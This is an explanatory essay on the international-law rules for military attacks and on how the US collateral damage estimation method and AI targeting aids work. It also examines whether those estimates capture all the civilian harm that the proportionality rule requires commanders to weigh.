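# The legal status of automated damage estimates and decision aids in military targeting

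## The rules on attacks and the people they address

Armed forces use software to forecast how many civilians an attack will harm, and increasingly to find targets, recommend weapons and support the legal assessment of a strike. Military staff call the forecast a collateral damage estimate, which they produce before the strike by a fixed method and express as a number or a level of risk. The broader category is decision aids, or decision support systems, which give people information or recommendations for a targeting decision but do not themselves launch an attack.

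Such software is already in routine use. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital map and mission control platform, in all its combatant commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Task & Purpose, a US military news site, quoted a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, that American forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran with more than 2,000 munitions within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes, though staff may have prepared many of the targets long before. China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain also use AI in targeting, according to *Defence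 AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI.

Most of the rules that govern automated damage estimates and decision aids in targeting are older than the software. They belong to the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, which governs how wars are fought. It is separate from the law on whether a state may go to war, and it binds both sides, whoever started the fighting.

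### Treaty and custom

The law of armed conflict comes mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom. Custom is what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. The main treaty text on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it. So when American and Israeli forces struck Iran in 2026, the Protocol did not bind any of the three states as a treaty, and the rules on attacks applied to them as custom.

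Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, reports general agreement that the proportionality rule (the ban on attacks that cause excessive civilian harm) is part of customary law. The customary rule applies in civil wars, where the treaties do not contain it, and binds organised armed groups as much as states. Its scope is less certain. Some lawyers think it is broader than the treaty rule and also protects people other than civilians, such as wounded soldiers. Gillard takes the Protocol's wording as an accurate statement of both the treaty rule and the customary one.

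Article 57(3) of the Protocol obliges an attacker who can choose between several targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. When NATO (2016) put a similar sentence into its targeting doctrine, the United States entered a reservation saying that it did not subscribe to the language as drafted. A designer who builds "least harmful target first" into a ranking tool is therefore following a treaty duty for most NATO armies, but for the United States that duty is less settled, in the American view of 2016.

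### Three rules for every attack

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a defensive artillery barrage is an attack just as a bombing raid is. Every attack must satisfy three rules, which are easier to tell apart with an example. An army wants to destroy an enemy ammunition warehouse next to a block of flats.

Under the rule of distinction in Articles 48 and 52, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling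 at the time". The warehouse qualifies because of its use. If the enemy emptied it last week and has no plans to return, it no longer qualifies, whatever last month's satellite images showed. In case of doubt, a building normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, is presumed not to be serving the military (Article 52(3)), and a person is presumed to be a civilian (Article 50(1)).

The proportionality rule appears in Article 51(5)(b) as a prohibition and in Article 57(2)(a)(iii) as a duty to refrain from deciding to launch an attack. It covers an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury, damage to civilian objects, or some combination of them, "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm is harm to civilians from an attack on a military target. A bomb aimed at civilian flats breaks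 the rule of distinction, and no military advantage can justify it. On Gillard's reading, the advantage must be military and cannot be merely speculative, so political benefits and a drop in civilian morale do not count. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive". Proportionality also has different meanings in the law of self-defence and in the law on police use of force, and public argument about strikes often confuses them.

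Article 57 requires precautions in attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, "with a view to avoiding, and in any event to minimizing" incidental harm. For the warehouse, this could mean a smaller bomb, an approach that throws debris away from the flats, or a strike when the residents are out. Planners must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

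Article 57(1) adds a general duty to these specific ones. Whoever conducts a military operation must take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. The detailed list in Article 57(2) applies only to attacks. An analyst who feeds location data into a tool that will later propose targets is not carrying out an attack, so the list may not yet apply, but the work can still be part of a military operation and therefore subject to the duty of constant care. That duty clearly begins before the aircraft takes off, but how far back it reaches, and whether it covers the people who configure a system months earlier, is open to argument.

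### Those who plan or decide

Most of the Protocol's rules on attacks bind the parties to the conflict as a whole, but Article 57(2)(a) places duties on particular people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Gillard calls this unusual but not unique, since the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war also places duties on the camp commander.

The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57(2) has raised the question of whether its duties apply only above a certain rank. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it declared that the article bound only commanders at battalion level or above, but it withdrew that reservation in 2005. Gillard sees no reason to set a minimum rank, since the prohibition in Article 51 already binds a party through all its organs. The British military manual, which Gillard quotes, assigns responsibility to anyone with discretion over how the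 attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. That seems the better reading. It means that the same rule applies at every rank, though rank affects how much information and analysis the law can demand of someone. It also means that a senior officer's signature cannot make an unlawful strike lawful, even where policy requires that signature.

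Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The provision does not say who bears this duty. Britain declared on ratification that it extends only to people who have the authority and practical possibility to stop the attack. Gillard applies it to everyone in a position to see the problem, including the crew carrying out the order, but adds that the crew need not redo the commander's weighing on the same facts. A pilot who sees children in the warehouse yard, for example, has a new fact to consider.

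On this reading, the rules apply to more people on a targeting staff than the officer who gives the order. Anyone who assembles the case for a target or selects the weapon is planning an attack in any ordinary sense of the word, even if a program produced the first draft. It is much more doubtful that a contractor who wrote the program is also planning one.

### A judgement made before the strike

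The proportionality rule depends on the harm that "may be expected" from an attack and the advantage "anticipated", judged by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Suppose the army watches the flats for a week, sees the residents leave and strikes the warehouse, killing a family hiding in the cellar. Their deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful. Now suppose a commander expects forty residents to die in a strike to destroy a few crates of rifle ammunition and orders it anyway, but the bomb fails to explode. The commander has still broken the rule, because the breach lies in deciding to launch the attack.

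Planners cannot rely on ignorance as an excuse, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify obliges them to seek information. The results of an attack can be evidence of what planners could have foreseen, and Gillard includes experience from past attacks in the information that a force should collect. But a commander has to apply the rule to the harm expected before the attack, and a collateral damage estimate matters legally because that expectation often comes from it.

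Many lawyers place the proportionality judgement last, because planners do not know what harm is left to weigh until they have verified the target and done what they feasibly can to reduce the harm. If the large bomb would kill twelve residents and a smaller one, equally effective and equally available, would kill two, then using the large bomb is unlawful even if twelve deaths would not have been excessive. Planners who started by asking whether twelve deaths were too many would have missed the breach. Gillard lists the steps in the same order (verify, minimise, then weigh) but allows that forces may vary the sequence. In practice they have to move back and forth between the steps, because choosing between the two bombs already requires a harm estimate for each. The same estimate therefore serves two rules, since planners use it to find the less harmful option and the commander then uses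 it to judge whether the harm expected from that option is excessive.

### Six phases, and who acts in each

Military staffs carry out the steps on which the law depends as part of a routine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American version, the joint targeting cycle, in six phases that may overlap and repeat. The 2018 edition is the latest open to the public. The Pentagon revised the publication in September 2024 and again in April 2026 without releasing either revision, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

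In phase 1 the commander sets objectives, such as cutting off the enemy's ammunition, as well as priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. This is the least automated part of the cycle, and it shapes everything after it, including what a search tool will look for.

Intelligence analysts do most of the work in phase 2, target development. They work out how the enemy's supply system functions, open an electronic folder on the warehouse and gather evidence that it is what they think it is. The doctrine also provides for optional vetting, in which other intelligence agencies check the folder, but the results do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. In validation, a board or similar body then tests the target against the commander's guidance, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Software that finds targets is used in this phase. Bloomberg reports that the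 April 2026 revision foresees AI that compares data from several sensors to corroborate what each has collected.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to the target's weak points and estimate the effects. Trained and certified staff also prepare the collateral damage estimate, usually with software that combines the weapon's effects with data on nearby buildings and people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the estimate is meant to characterise risk "for a commander". They warn that it holds only for the conditions under which staff made it, and that minor changes in targeting can shift the result. For example, an estimate made for a night strike on the warehouse is not a reliable guide to the effects of a strike at noon.

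The commander's decision and the assignment of aircraft or other forces both come in phase 4. Software that ranks targets or proposes pairings of target and weapon has its greatest influence in this phase, because it shapes which options reach the commander and in what order. The legal adviser, whom the doctrine calls the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and staff on the law and the rules of engagement in any phase where they recommend or decide on targets. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make such advisers available.

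In phase 5 the unit plans the strike in detail and then carries it out. The crew checks that the target is still there and still military, and the duty to cancel mainly applies in this phase. In phase 6 analysts assess what the strike achieved, and their findings ought to improve the next estimate.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually the present 24 hours, and staff do the same work as in deliberate targeting but much faster. The same general standards of diligence and rigour apply under the doctrine, although the target file may hold less detail. The legal rules are also the same, although less may be feasible. A tool that merely saves time in deliberate planning may supply most of the information a commander has in a dynamic strike.

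### Four kinds of tool

Public debate tends to put all of this software under "AI targeting", which hides legal differences. Four things need separating.

An estimating tool forecasts the harm from hitting an already chosen target with a given weapon, so its output bears on precautions and proportionality. A target-finding tool works earlier, searching images, intercepted signals or other data for objects or people that may be military. It bears on distinction, and if it mistakes a bakery for an ammunition store, even a careful damage estimate will not correct the error. A recommending tool proposes a course of action, such as which target to strike first, with what, and from where. A single ranking can combine judgements about all three rules, which makes this tool the hardest of the three to check. All three are decision aids, and a person must act on the output before anything happens.

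The Pentagon defines a weapon as fully autonomous if, once activated, it is able and authorised to select and attack targets without further human intervention, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Semi-autonomous weapons can attack targets that people have selected, including a "discrete group of potential targets", a phrase whose limits are unclear.

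The categories describe functions, so one product may fall into several of them, whatever its label. A force that connects a target-finding tool to a launcher so that each match triggers a shot has turned a decision aid into an autonomous weapon. Bloomberg reports that the April 2026 revision envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would further blur the line between decision aids and autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The revised doctrine keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law, whatever automated tool they use.

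No treaty rule specifically mentions tools that estimate damage, find targets or make recommendations. CNN, drawing on legal experts for a report on AI in targeting, reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where in the process AI may be used. The general rules still apply to anyone who uses such a tool, but they leave three questions to interpretation. The first is what legal weight the output carries for a commander who follows or overrides it. The second is whether the output may ever determine if a strike goes ahead, or only inform the person who decides. The third is, if a person must decide, what that person has to know, consider and be able to stop for the decision to count as human judgement.

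## How a collateral damage estimate is calculated

The United States has released enough of its method for an outsider to redo the arithmetic. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies to all American commands. It is the third edition. The first edition (2009) replaced a manual from 2007.

Analysts now work from a newer edition. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), which covers US military training, cites one dated 31 July 2024. That edition is probably restricted, since students on the course need a secret clearance and Defense Daily, a trade publication, described an earlier successor to the 2015 edition as classified. Some figures may have changed, but the 2026 course still teaches the same five levels of analysis and uses a casualty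 worksheet.

The course takes five days and ends with a practical and a written exam. Students need 80 percent in each, and anyone who fails must repeat the whole course. Schools run by NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same teaching material, so the American method also shapes other armed forces' estimates.

As a matter of policy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require combatant commanders to apply the method when they evaluate proportionality. But they also say that it neither limits nor increases anyone's obligations under the law of armed conflict, and that it should not be treated as state practice for the purposes of customary law. The method also may not be the sole reason for holding fire on a lawful target. The French armed forces' doctrine centre took a similar position, presenting its own method as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework (CICDE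 2014).

### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions that a force must answer before it attacks any target. In slightly simplified form they are:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or special hazards, such as a chemical store, within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Can a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
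4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The questions follow the law closely, from distinction through precautions to proportionality, but the calculation covers only some of them. In the appendix on casualties, the Joint Chiefs say that the casualty estimate answers the fourth and fifth questions, but they quote only the second half of the fifth, which asks whether the decision must go to a higher commander. The calculation contains no measure of military advantage, so it cannot show that harm is excessive.

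### The radius and the hazard area

Analysts answer the second question using a map or an aerial image. The collateral effects radius is the distance within which a given weapon endangers civilians more than the method allows. Analysts measure this radius outwards from the aimpoint or the outline of the target, and the ground it covers is the collateral hazard area. If the radius is 60 metres, measured from the wall of an ammunition warehouse, a block of flats 40 metres from that wall is inside the hazard area.

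A joint technical group works out the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models, and issues them in tables that are not public. Each radius combines the reach of the warhead's main effect with an allowance for two errors, the weapon's distance from its aim point and the target's distance from its recorded coordinates. The allowance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so errors of 6 and 8 metres give an allowance of 10 metres. Each error figure is the distance that 90 percent of cases stay within. Roughly one weapon in ten will therefore land further off than the allowance, though the group also rounds the radii up.

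The tables reflect a policy choice about how much danger is tolerable. At levels 1 to 3, the limit is a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound, meaning one that incapacitates a person and requires treatment at a medical facility. The Joint Chiefs of Staff specify that this chance is calculated for a hypothetical person standing unprotected on open rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform.

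At level 4 the limit is instead less than 1 percent structural damage to buildings from blast. (Elsewhere the same instruction gives it as a less than 1 percent *probability* of such damage, which is a different limit.) The limit changes because civilians are assumed to be indoors, where a collapsing building is the main danger. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although forces had seen in operations that it was a significant hazard to civilians.

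A "low" estimate does not mean that planners expect nobody to be hurt, because these limits are small but not zero. Suppose fifty people are standing in a market just outside the hazard area, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious wound. On average, two or three would be seriously wounded, yet the analyst would report a low estimate with no casualty figure. The real risk at the edge of the hazard area is often smaller because of the error allowance and the rounding.

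### What "low" and "high" mean

An analyst starts at level 1 and stops at the first level that gives a low result. At levels 1 to 4, the result is low if no civilian object lies inside the hazard area. If one does, the result is high and the analyst goes on to the next level, where the choice of weapons is narrower and the hazard radius generally smaller.

| Level | What the analyst uses | Limit for a "low" result |
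|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | One radius meant to cover nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% chance of a serious wound at the edge of the hazard area |
| 2. General analysis | A radius for guided weapons as a class | Same as level 1 |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | A radius for a particular weapon | Same as level 1 |
| 4. Refined analysis | A radius that also depends on how nearby buildings are constructed | Under 1% structural damage from blast |
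| 5. Casualty analysis | An estimated number of casualties | A number no higher than the casualty threshold |

Most of the factual work happens at level 1, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the most important and complex step. Analysts confirm that someone has identified the target and that it is a valid military target, and the process stops if they can't confirm both. They then map the civilian buildings, any known human shields, and hazards such as fuel or chemical stores. If their imagery is more than 90 days old, they have to tell the commander about the additional risk. Some targets go to level 5 however far away the neighbours are, including "dual-use" targets, which serve military and civilian purposes, as a power station may.

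At levels 1 to 4, a label of "high" means only that the analysis has to continue. A label of "low" means that the strike stays within the method's tolerance if the crew keeps to that level's conditions, which get stricter as the levels rise.

At level 5, whether a strike is labeled low or high depends on the casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval. A later Defense Daily report calls the threshold a former measure. Under the 2015 text, a strike expected to kill or injure 15 civilians is low if the threshold is 20, and a strike with one expected casualty is high if the threshold is zero. The Secretary of Defense or the president decides on strikes labeled high at level 5, unless they have delegated the decision.

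### The casualty formula

Level 5 is the only level that produces a number of people. For each building or open space that the radius reaches, the analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the total floor area multiplied by the fraction of the building inside the radius. The analyst estimates that fraction to the nearest 5 percent. Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor is the share of those people counted as likely casualties. It is 1.0 for people outdoors, people inside a dual-use target, and people in any building that reaches into the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for people in buildings that reach only the outer half.

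In this example, the block of flats next to the warehouse measures 100 by 50 feet and has three floors, a quarter of it lies inside the radius, and 4 people live in every 1,000 square feet. The density is invented because the table in the released instruction is blank. The total floor area is 100 × 50 × 3 = 15,000 square feet, and a quarter of that is 3,750. Dividing by 1,000 and multiplying by 4 gives 15 people. At a factor of 1.0 the estimate is 15 casualties. At 0.25 it is 3.75, and analysts round the final total up to 4.

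If the density is 8 instead of 4, the estimates become 30 and 8. The formula only multiplies, so a proportional error in any input produces the same proportional error in the result, apart from rounding. At the original density, the whole block would hold 60 people. If displaced families have moved in and it now holds 200, the same calculation with the true number gives 50 casualties at factor 1.0, but an analyst who relies on the table will still report 15.

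The casualty factor is the crudest of the inputs. If one corner of the flats reaches into the inner half of the radius, the factor is 1.0 for the whole affected part of the building. Moving the aimpoint slightly, so that the corner falls outside the inner half, can reduce the estimate from 15 to 4, although the danger to the residents barely changes. Rounding the affected fraction has a smaller effect. Using 30 percent instead of 25 would raise the estimate from 15 to 18.

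Each command is responsible for its own region's population density tables, which list nearly thirty kinds of place, from slum housing and schools to restaurants and stadiums. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the densities as standard maximum figures that reflect how people in the region normally use such places. The tables give separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If the estimate is 15 casualties by day and 30 by night, and the threshold is 20, the result is low with the restriction "Day attack only". The calculation then produces a precaution that the law may well require anyway.

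Commanders may replace the table's figures with better information, for instance from watching who comes and goes (pattern-of-life analysis). The refined figure is valid only while the observation continues.

To get the total, the analyst adds up the estimates for all the affected places, any known involuntary human shields, and separate estimates from specialist agencies if the attack could release toxic substances or cause a flood. The total covers civilians and "noncombatants", a term the Joint Chiefs use for military medics, chaplains, prisoners and the wounded. Their glossary defines casualties to include the injured, so an estimate of 15 could mean fifteen dead, fifteen injured or any mixture.

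### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the calculation excludes secondary explosions, such as ammunition or fuel that blows up when the weapon hits, because nobody can consistently measure or predict them. In the warehouse example, a secondary explosion is probably the greatest danger to the flats. The figure of 15 covers only the weapon, so planners need another source to estimate what the stored ammunition might do.

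The method also omits people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. Analysts must count foreseeable crowds, such as those at a football match or in rush-hour traffic. The calculation assumes that weapons and guidance systems work as designed and that the crew does not change its tactics on the way. Most of the weapons data assume rolling ground and soft soil, and on flat open ground the actual radius can be significantly larger than the published one.

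Many attacks involve no estimate of this kind. The instruction does not require one for tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft cannon, although the legal rules still apply. When time is short, a forward observer or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate and pass it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase risk, and they want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain.

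Several features raise the estimate, including the rounding, the maximum densities and the factor of 1.0, which treats everybody in the affected area as a casualty. The Joint Chiefs therefore call the result a conservative characterisation of risk. That seems fair when a working weapon hits the right target and the buildings around it hold roughly the expected number of people. It isn't fair for the forecast as a whole, because an omitted danger counts as zero however large it is, and there is no reason to expect the overestimates to cancel the omissions. How the omissions affect a commander's legal duties depends on which kinds of harm the proportionality rule covers.

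The Joint Chiefs warn that nobody should treat the values as "ground truth" and that staff must never present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". In a footnote that may matter more than either warning, they report that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to feedback from operations. Analysts assume that the people inside a target are the enemy and do not count them, unless the target is dual-use or contains known human shields. If a bakery were mistaken for an ammunition store, the estimate would therefore leave out the bakers inside.

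The 2015 edition also reworded the first of the five questions to make clear that identification is not primarily the estimating analyst's job. The analyst should check that someone has done it, but must largely trust the answer.

### What the software does

The calculation is simple enough to do on paper, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff designed it to work with or without an automated tool. When Defense Daily asked about the role of algorithms in 2021, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, replied that the method was not "an algorithm or computer program" but a deliberate process carried out by trained analysts. They may use the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool (DCiDE), which needs their direct input. According to a 2019 Air Force document, however, the "joint community" had made the tool mandatory for analysing explosive and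 other physical weapons.

The Joint Targeting School allows students 90 minutes for the practical exam if they use an electronic format or worksheet and 105 minutes if they use a calculator, which gives an idea of how much labour the software saves. The school teaches its one-hour lesson on automated programs after both exams and does not test students on it.

Automated tools do the geometry and arithmetic of a collateral damage estimate. They compare the hazard area with the recorded positions of protected sites, and accredited tools can adjust the casualty estimate where one building shields another. Errors in the records therefore carry over into the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates from some coarser satellite imagery are not accurate enough for automated tools, so a clinic plotted from such an image could wrongly appear to lie outside the hazard area.

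An analyst who selects "school, daytime" from the population tables is accepting other people's earlier judgement of how many people a school in that region usually holds. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, supplies tables in the order of priority that the commands set. If fighting has closed the schools or filled them with refugees, someone on the staff has to notice and replace the figure, because the program will still run with the old one.

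Machine learning could change this part of the process more than it changes the arithmetic. In principle, a model could use recent imagery or telephone data to predict how many people are in a building, instead of taking a regional norm from a table, and it could replace the two casualty factors with a graded risk. Its estimates might well be more accurate, but they would be harder to check. Anyone can trace the figure of 15 back to a floor area, a fraction, a density and a factor, while a model's prediction may not be traceable in this way.

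*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a model for assessing attacks on AI systems, such as an enemy's decision aid. Instead of machine learning, the model uses a structured vocabulary of concepts (systems, attack methods, effects, civilian dependencies) and explicit rules for reasoning about them. Under one rule, if the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and the severity is "severe", the program flags the attack for measures to reduce the harm. A reviewer can see which values triggered the flag.

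Maathuis and Cools demonstrate the model on a single invented case, in which malware disables a military decision aid that shares its data infrastructure with civilian hospitals. The example involves the loss of a service, a kind of harm that the casualty formula leaves out. Because the case is invented, there is no real outcome against which to check the model's probabilities.

### Evidence on accuracy

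There is little public evidence of how accurate the American method is. A 2018 study that Larry Lewis co-wrote, quoted in Defense Daily, found that the formal process had "never been calibrated with real world data" to test how well it predicts outcomes. Lewis, then at the US research organisation CNA, had also worked on a 2010 Joint Staff study that called for such a test. When Defense Daily asked him in 2021 how effective DCiDE was, he replied, "we don't really have an answer". The Pentagon had released no information on its effectiveness.

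In another Defense Daily report, the Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with weapons and strike analysis. This does not conflict with Lewis's call to compare the final figure with what happened. Weapons tests and combat observations can show whether a radius is about right, but not whether the density table put the right number of people in the building or whether a quarter of those in the outer ring really become casualties. In the later Defense Daily report, Lewis rejected the view that such statistics are impractical and said that he and others do observe differences between predicted and actual harm.

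Calibration would not necessarily make the rules stricter for commanders. The 2018 study noted that the method may overestimate casualties in some situations, and that correcting this would give forces more freedom to act. Lewis blamed the lack of progress on the fact that the work had no dedicated resources and no one in the military was responsible for it.

Lewis worried most about strikes on buildings that killed civilians nobody had expected during the approval process. Defense Daily described one from the battle for Mosul. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a guided bomb on two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building, within 65 metres of Iraqi troops. The bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Staff made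 no estimate just before the strike because the threat to the troops was immediate and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were probably not there. The records conflict on whether the command had received warnings of a high risk.

The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, found that the approving commander had not known about the civilians and would not have approved the strike had he known. John Emery, who has written on algorithms and due care in targeted killing, blamed the failure to make a proper estimate and planners who assumed away a foreseeable risk. Emery is right that time pressure does not fully explain the failure, since analysts can run the basic calculation quickly. But an estimate based on the same information would probably have been low, because the analysts believed the building was nearly empty and the method excludes secondary explosions.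 It would have helped mainly if it had prompted someone to ask again who was inside.

A single strike that causes more or fewer casualties than forecast is little evidence of the estimates' average accuracy. A test would need to compare the estimates for many strikes with careful counts of the dead and injured, made with equal effort whether the estimate was high or low. It would also have to account for strikes that analysts settled at levels 1 to 4, which have no casualty estimate to check. Leaving them out would miss the cases in which planners expected little or no harm and people died.

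## Whether the estimate covers the harm the law asks about

A low collateral damage estimate for the ammunition warehouse covers only the weapon's own effects on the flats next door. The proportionality rule covers the incidental harm that the attack as a whole "may be expected to cause", which may include harm the estimate leaves out.

### Expected harm

Additional Protocol I does not define the phrase. Gillard splits it into two tests, causation and foreseeability.

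An attack causes any harm that would not occur without it. Gillard makes one exception, for harm that comes from someone else's conduct and not from the physical effects of the attack. If the enemy shoots villagers in revenge for the bombing of a warehouse, their deaths do not count. Deaths do count when the bomb kills villagers whom the enemy forced to stand beside the warehouse.

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the planner's place should have foreseen it from the information that was available or could reasonably have been obtained. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that "feasible" precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, so staff with a week to prepare must find out more than a crew with ten minutes. A force that knows more than this minimum must use what it knows. Better sensors and software can therefore increase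 the harm that a force is legally expected to foresee.

Harm can be foreseeable without being likely. Gillard treats likelihood as a separate matter that affects how much weight the harm gets, not whether it counts. If there is a one in ten chance that the ammunition in the warehouse will explode and kill fifty people in the flats, the crudest way to weigh that harm is to multiply, which gives five deaths. The treaty prescribes no formula, and a commander might reasonably give a small chance of a catastrophe more weight than that. An estimate that leaves out the explosion in effect gives those fifty deaths no weight.

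### Which kinds of harm count

Death, injury and damage to civilian objects all count as incidental harm, but the American method of 2015 covers them unevenly.

| Harm | Under the proportionality rule | In the American estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Counts; an injury need not reach a minimum severity | Counts, if the weapon itself causes it and the people's presence is predictable |
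| Disease | Counts, on Gillard's reading | Covered only by separate specialist assessments, for example of a toxic release |
| Damage to homes and other civilian objects | Counts | Affects whether the analysis goes on to the next level, but not the casualty figure |
| Mental harm | Disputed | No place in the casualty formula |
| Displacement | Does not count by itself | No place in the casualty formula |
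| Death and disease after the loss of power or water | Counts if foreseeable, though experts disagree about how far | No place in the casualty formula |

Disease clearly counts, although the treaty uses the word "injury". If it did not, a commander planning a nuclear strike would have to consider burns from the blast but could ignore radiation sickness. Displacement is a harder case, because people who flee have lost a great deal without being killed or injured. Gillard proposes giving more weight to the destruction of homes than to the destruction of other buildings, such as offices, because families who lose their homes have to leave.

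The Protocol does not say whether mental harm counts. Two people who took part in the negotiations told Gillard that, as they remembered it, nobody had considered the issue, so the omission is not evidence that the drafters meant to exclude it. The case for counting it is also supported by the Protocol's ban on attacks intended mainly to terrorise civilians, and by how much medicine has learned about trauma since 1977. The objections are largely practical. People react differently to the same explosion, and if a town has been under fire for months, planners can hardly say how much suffering one more strike will add. Gillard accepts both difficulties but sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm. However, most of the state practice in Gillard's study does not take it into account, and the NATO targeting doctrine that mentions psychological effects also states that there is no agreed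 way of estimating them. An estimate without mental harm therefore does not clearly fall short of current law.

Delayed effects matter more in practice. Suppose a bomb destroys a power station, the water pumps stop, and people die weeks later from drinking dirty water. Experts drafting a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on whether commanders must consider such effects, or how far. Some lawyers would exclude harm that is too "remote" from the attack. Gillard replies that nobody has explained what "remote" means, and that the number of steps between the bomb and the death is irrelevant as long as each step was foreseeable. The wording of the rule supports this. It requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct", and the drafters could have required the same of the harm but did not.

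Lawyers agree more about people who depend on a target that also serves the military. If a power station supplies both a barracks and a hospital, it is a military objective. Damage to the station itself does not count in the proportionality assessment, but the deaths of patients who lose power do. Lawyers still disagree about losses that kill or injure nobody, such as the lessons that stop when the enemy bombs a one-room school that soldiers have turned into a communications centre. Gillard finds no basis in the proportionality rule for counting the lost lessons, though the general duty of constant care still applies.

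Planners can't leave out delayed harm by assuming that someone will repair the damage. At a 2016 meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Université Laval, many experts considered future repairs too speculative to affect the assessment. Gillard adds that it would be perverse to justify more harm by expecting aid agencies to relieve it. If sanctions prevent a country from importing spare parts and a damaged water plant stays broken for longer, the extra illness still counts as harm caused by the attack.

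Forecasting such effects is difficult, but American staffs already do it for some targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assign a naval office to estimate casualties from damaged dams, and a medical intelligence centre to assess the health risks of contaminated air, food, water and soil. A force that can estimate how a broken dam would harm a village downstream could probably, at least sometimes, estimate how damage to a power station would affect a hospital.

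### Why a low estimate is not enough

The mismatch leads to a simple argument:

1. A commander must consider all incidental harm that is reasonably foreseeable.
2. A collateral damage estimate omits some reasonably foreseeable harm.
3. So a low estimate cannot by itself show that an attack complies with the proportionality rule.

The argument holds even for a lawyer who would exclude remote harm and so objects to the word "all" in the first premise, because the estimate also leaves out harm that is not remote. If the ammunition in the warehouse blows up a second after the bomb hits, the attack immediately and directly kills the people in the flats. Disputes about mental harm and water supplies affect how much the estimate leaves out, but it leaves some harm out on even the narrowest reading of the law.

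The more serious objection is to the second premise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave secondary explosions out of the estimate because they consider them unpredictable. Harm that nobody can predict is arguably not "expected", so the estimate would omit nothing that the law requires. This is sometimes right. If Islamic State had filled a house with explosives and planners had no sign of them, the deaths from those explosives were not foreseeable, and leaving them out of the estimate made no legal difference.

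But the objection confuses foreseeing a danger with calculating its size. A planner can know that a warehouse full of ammunition may explode without knowing how far the blast will reach. Someone who cannot tell whether an explosion would kill five people or fifty has no reason to expect that it will kill none. Likewise, anyone can foresee that a busy road past the warehouse will have cars on it, even though no analyst can say which ones will be there at the moment of the strike.

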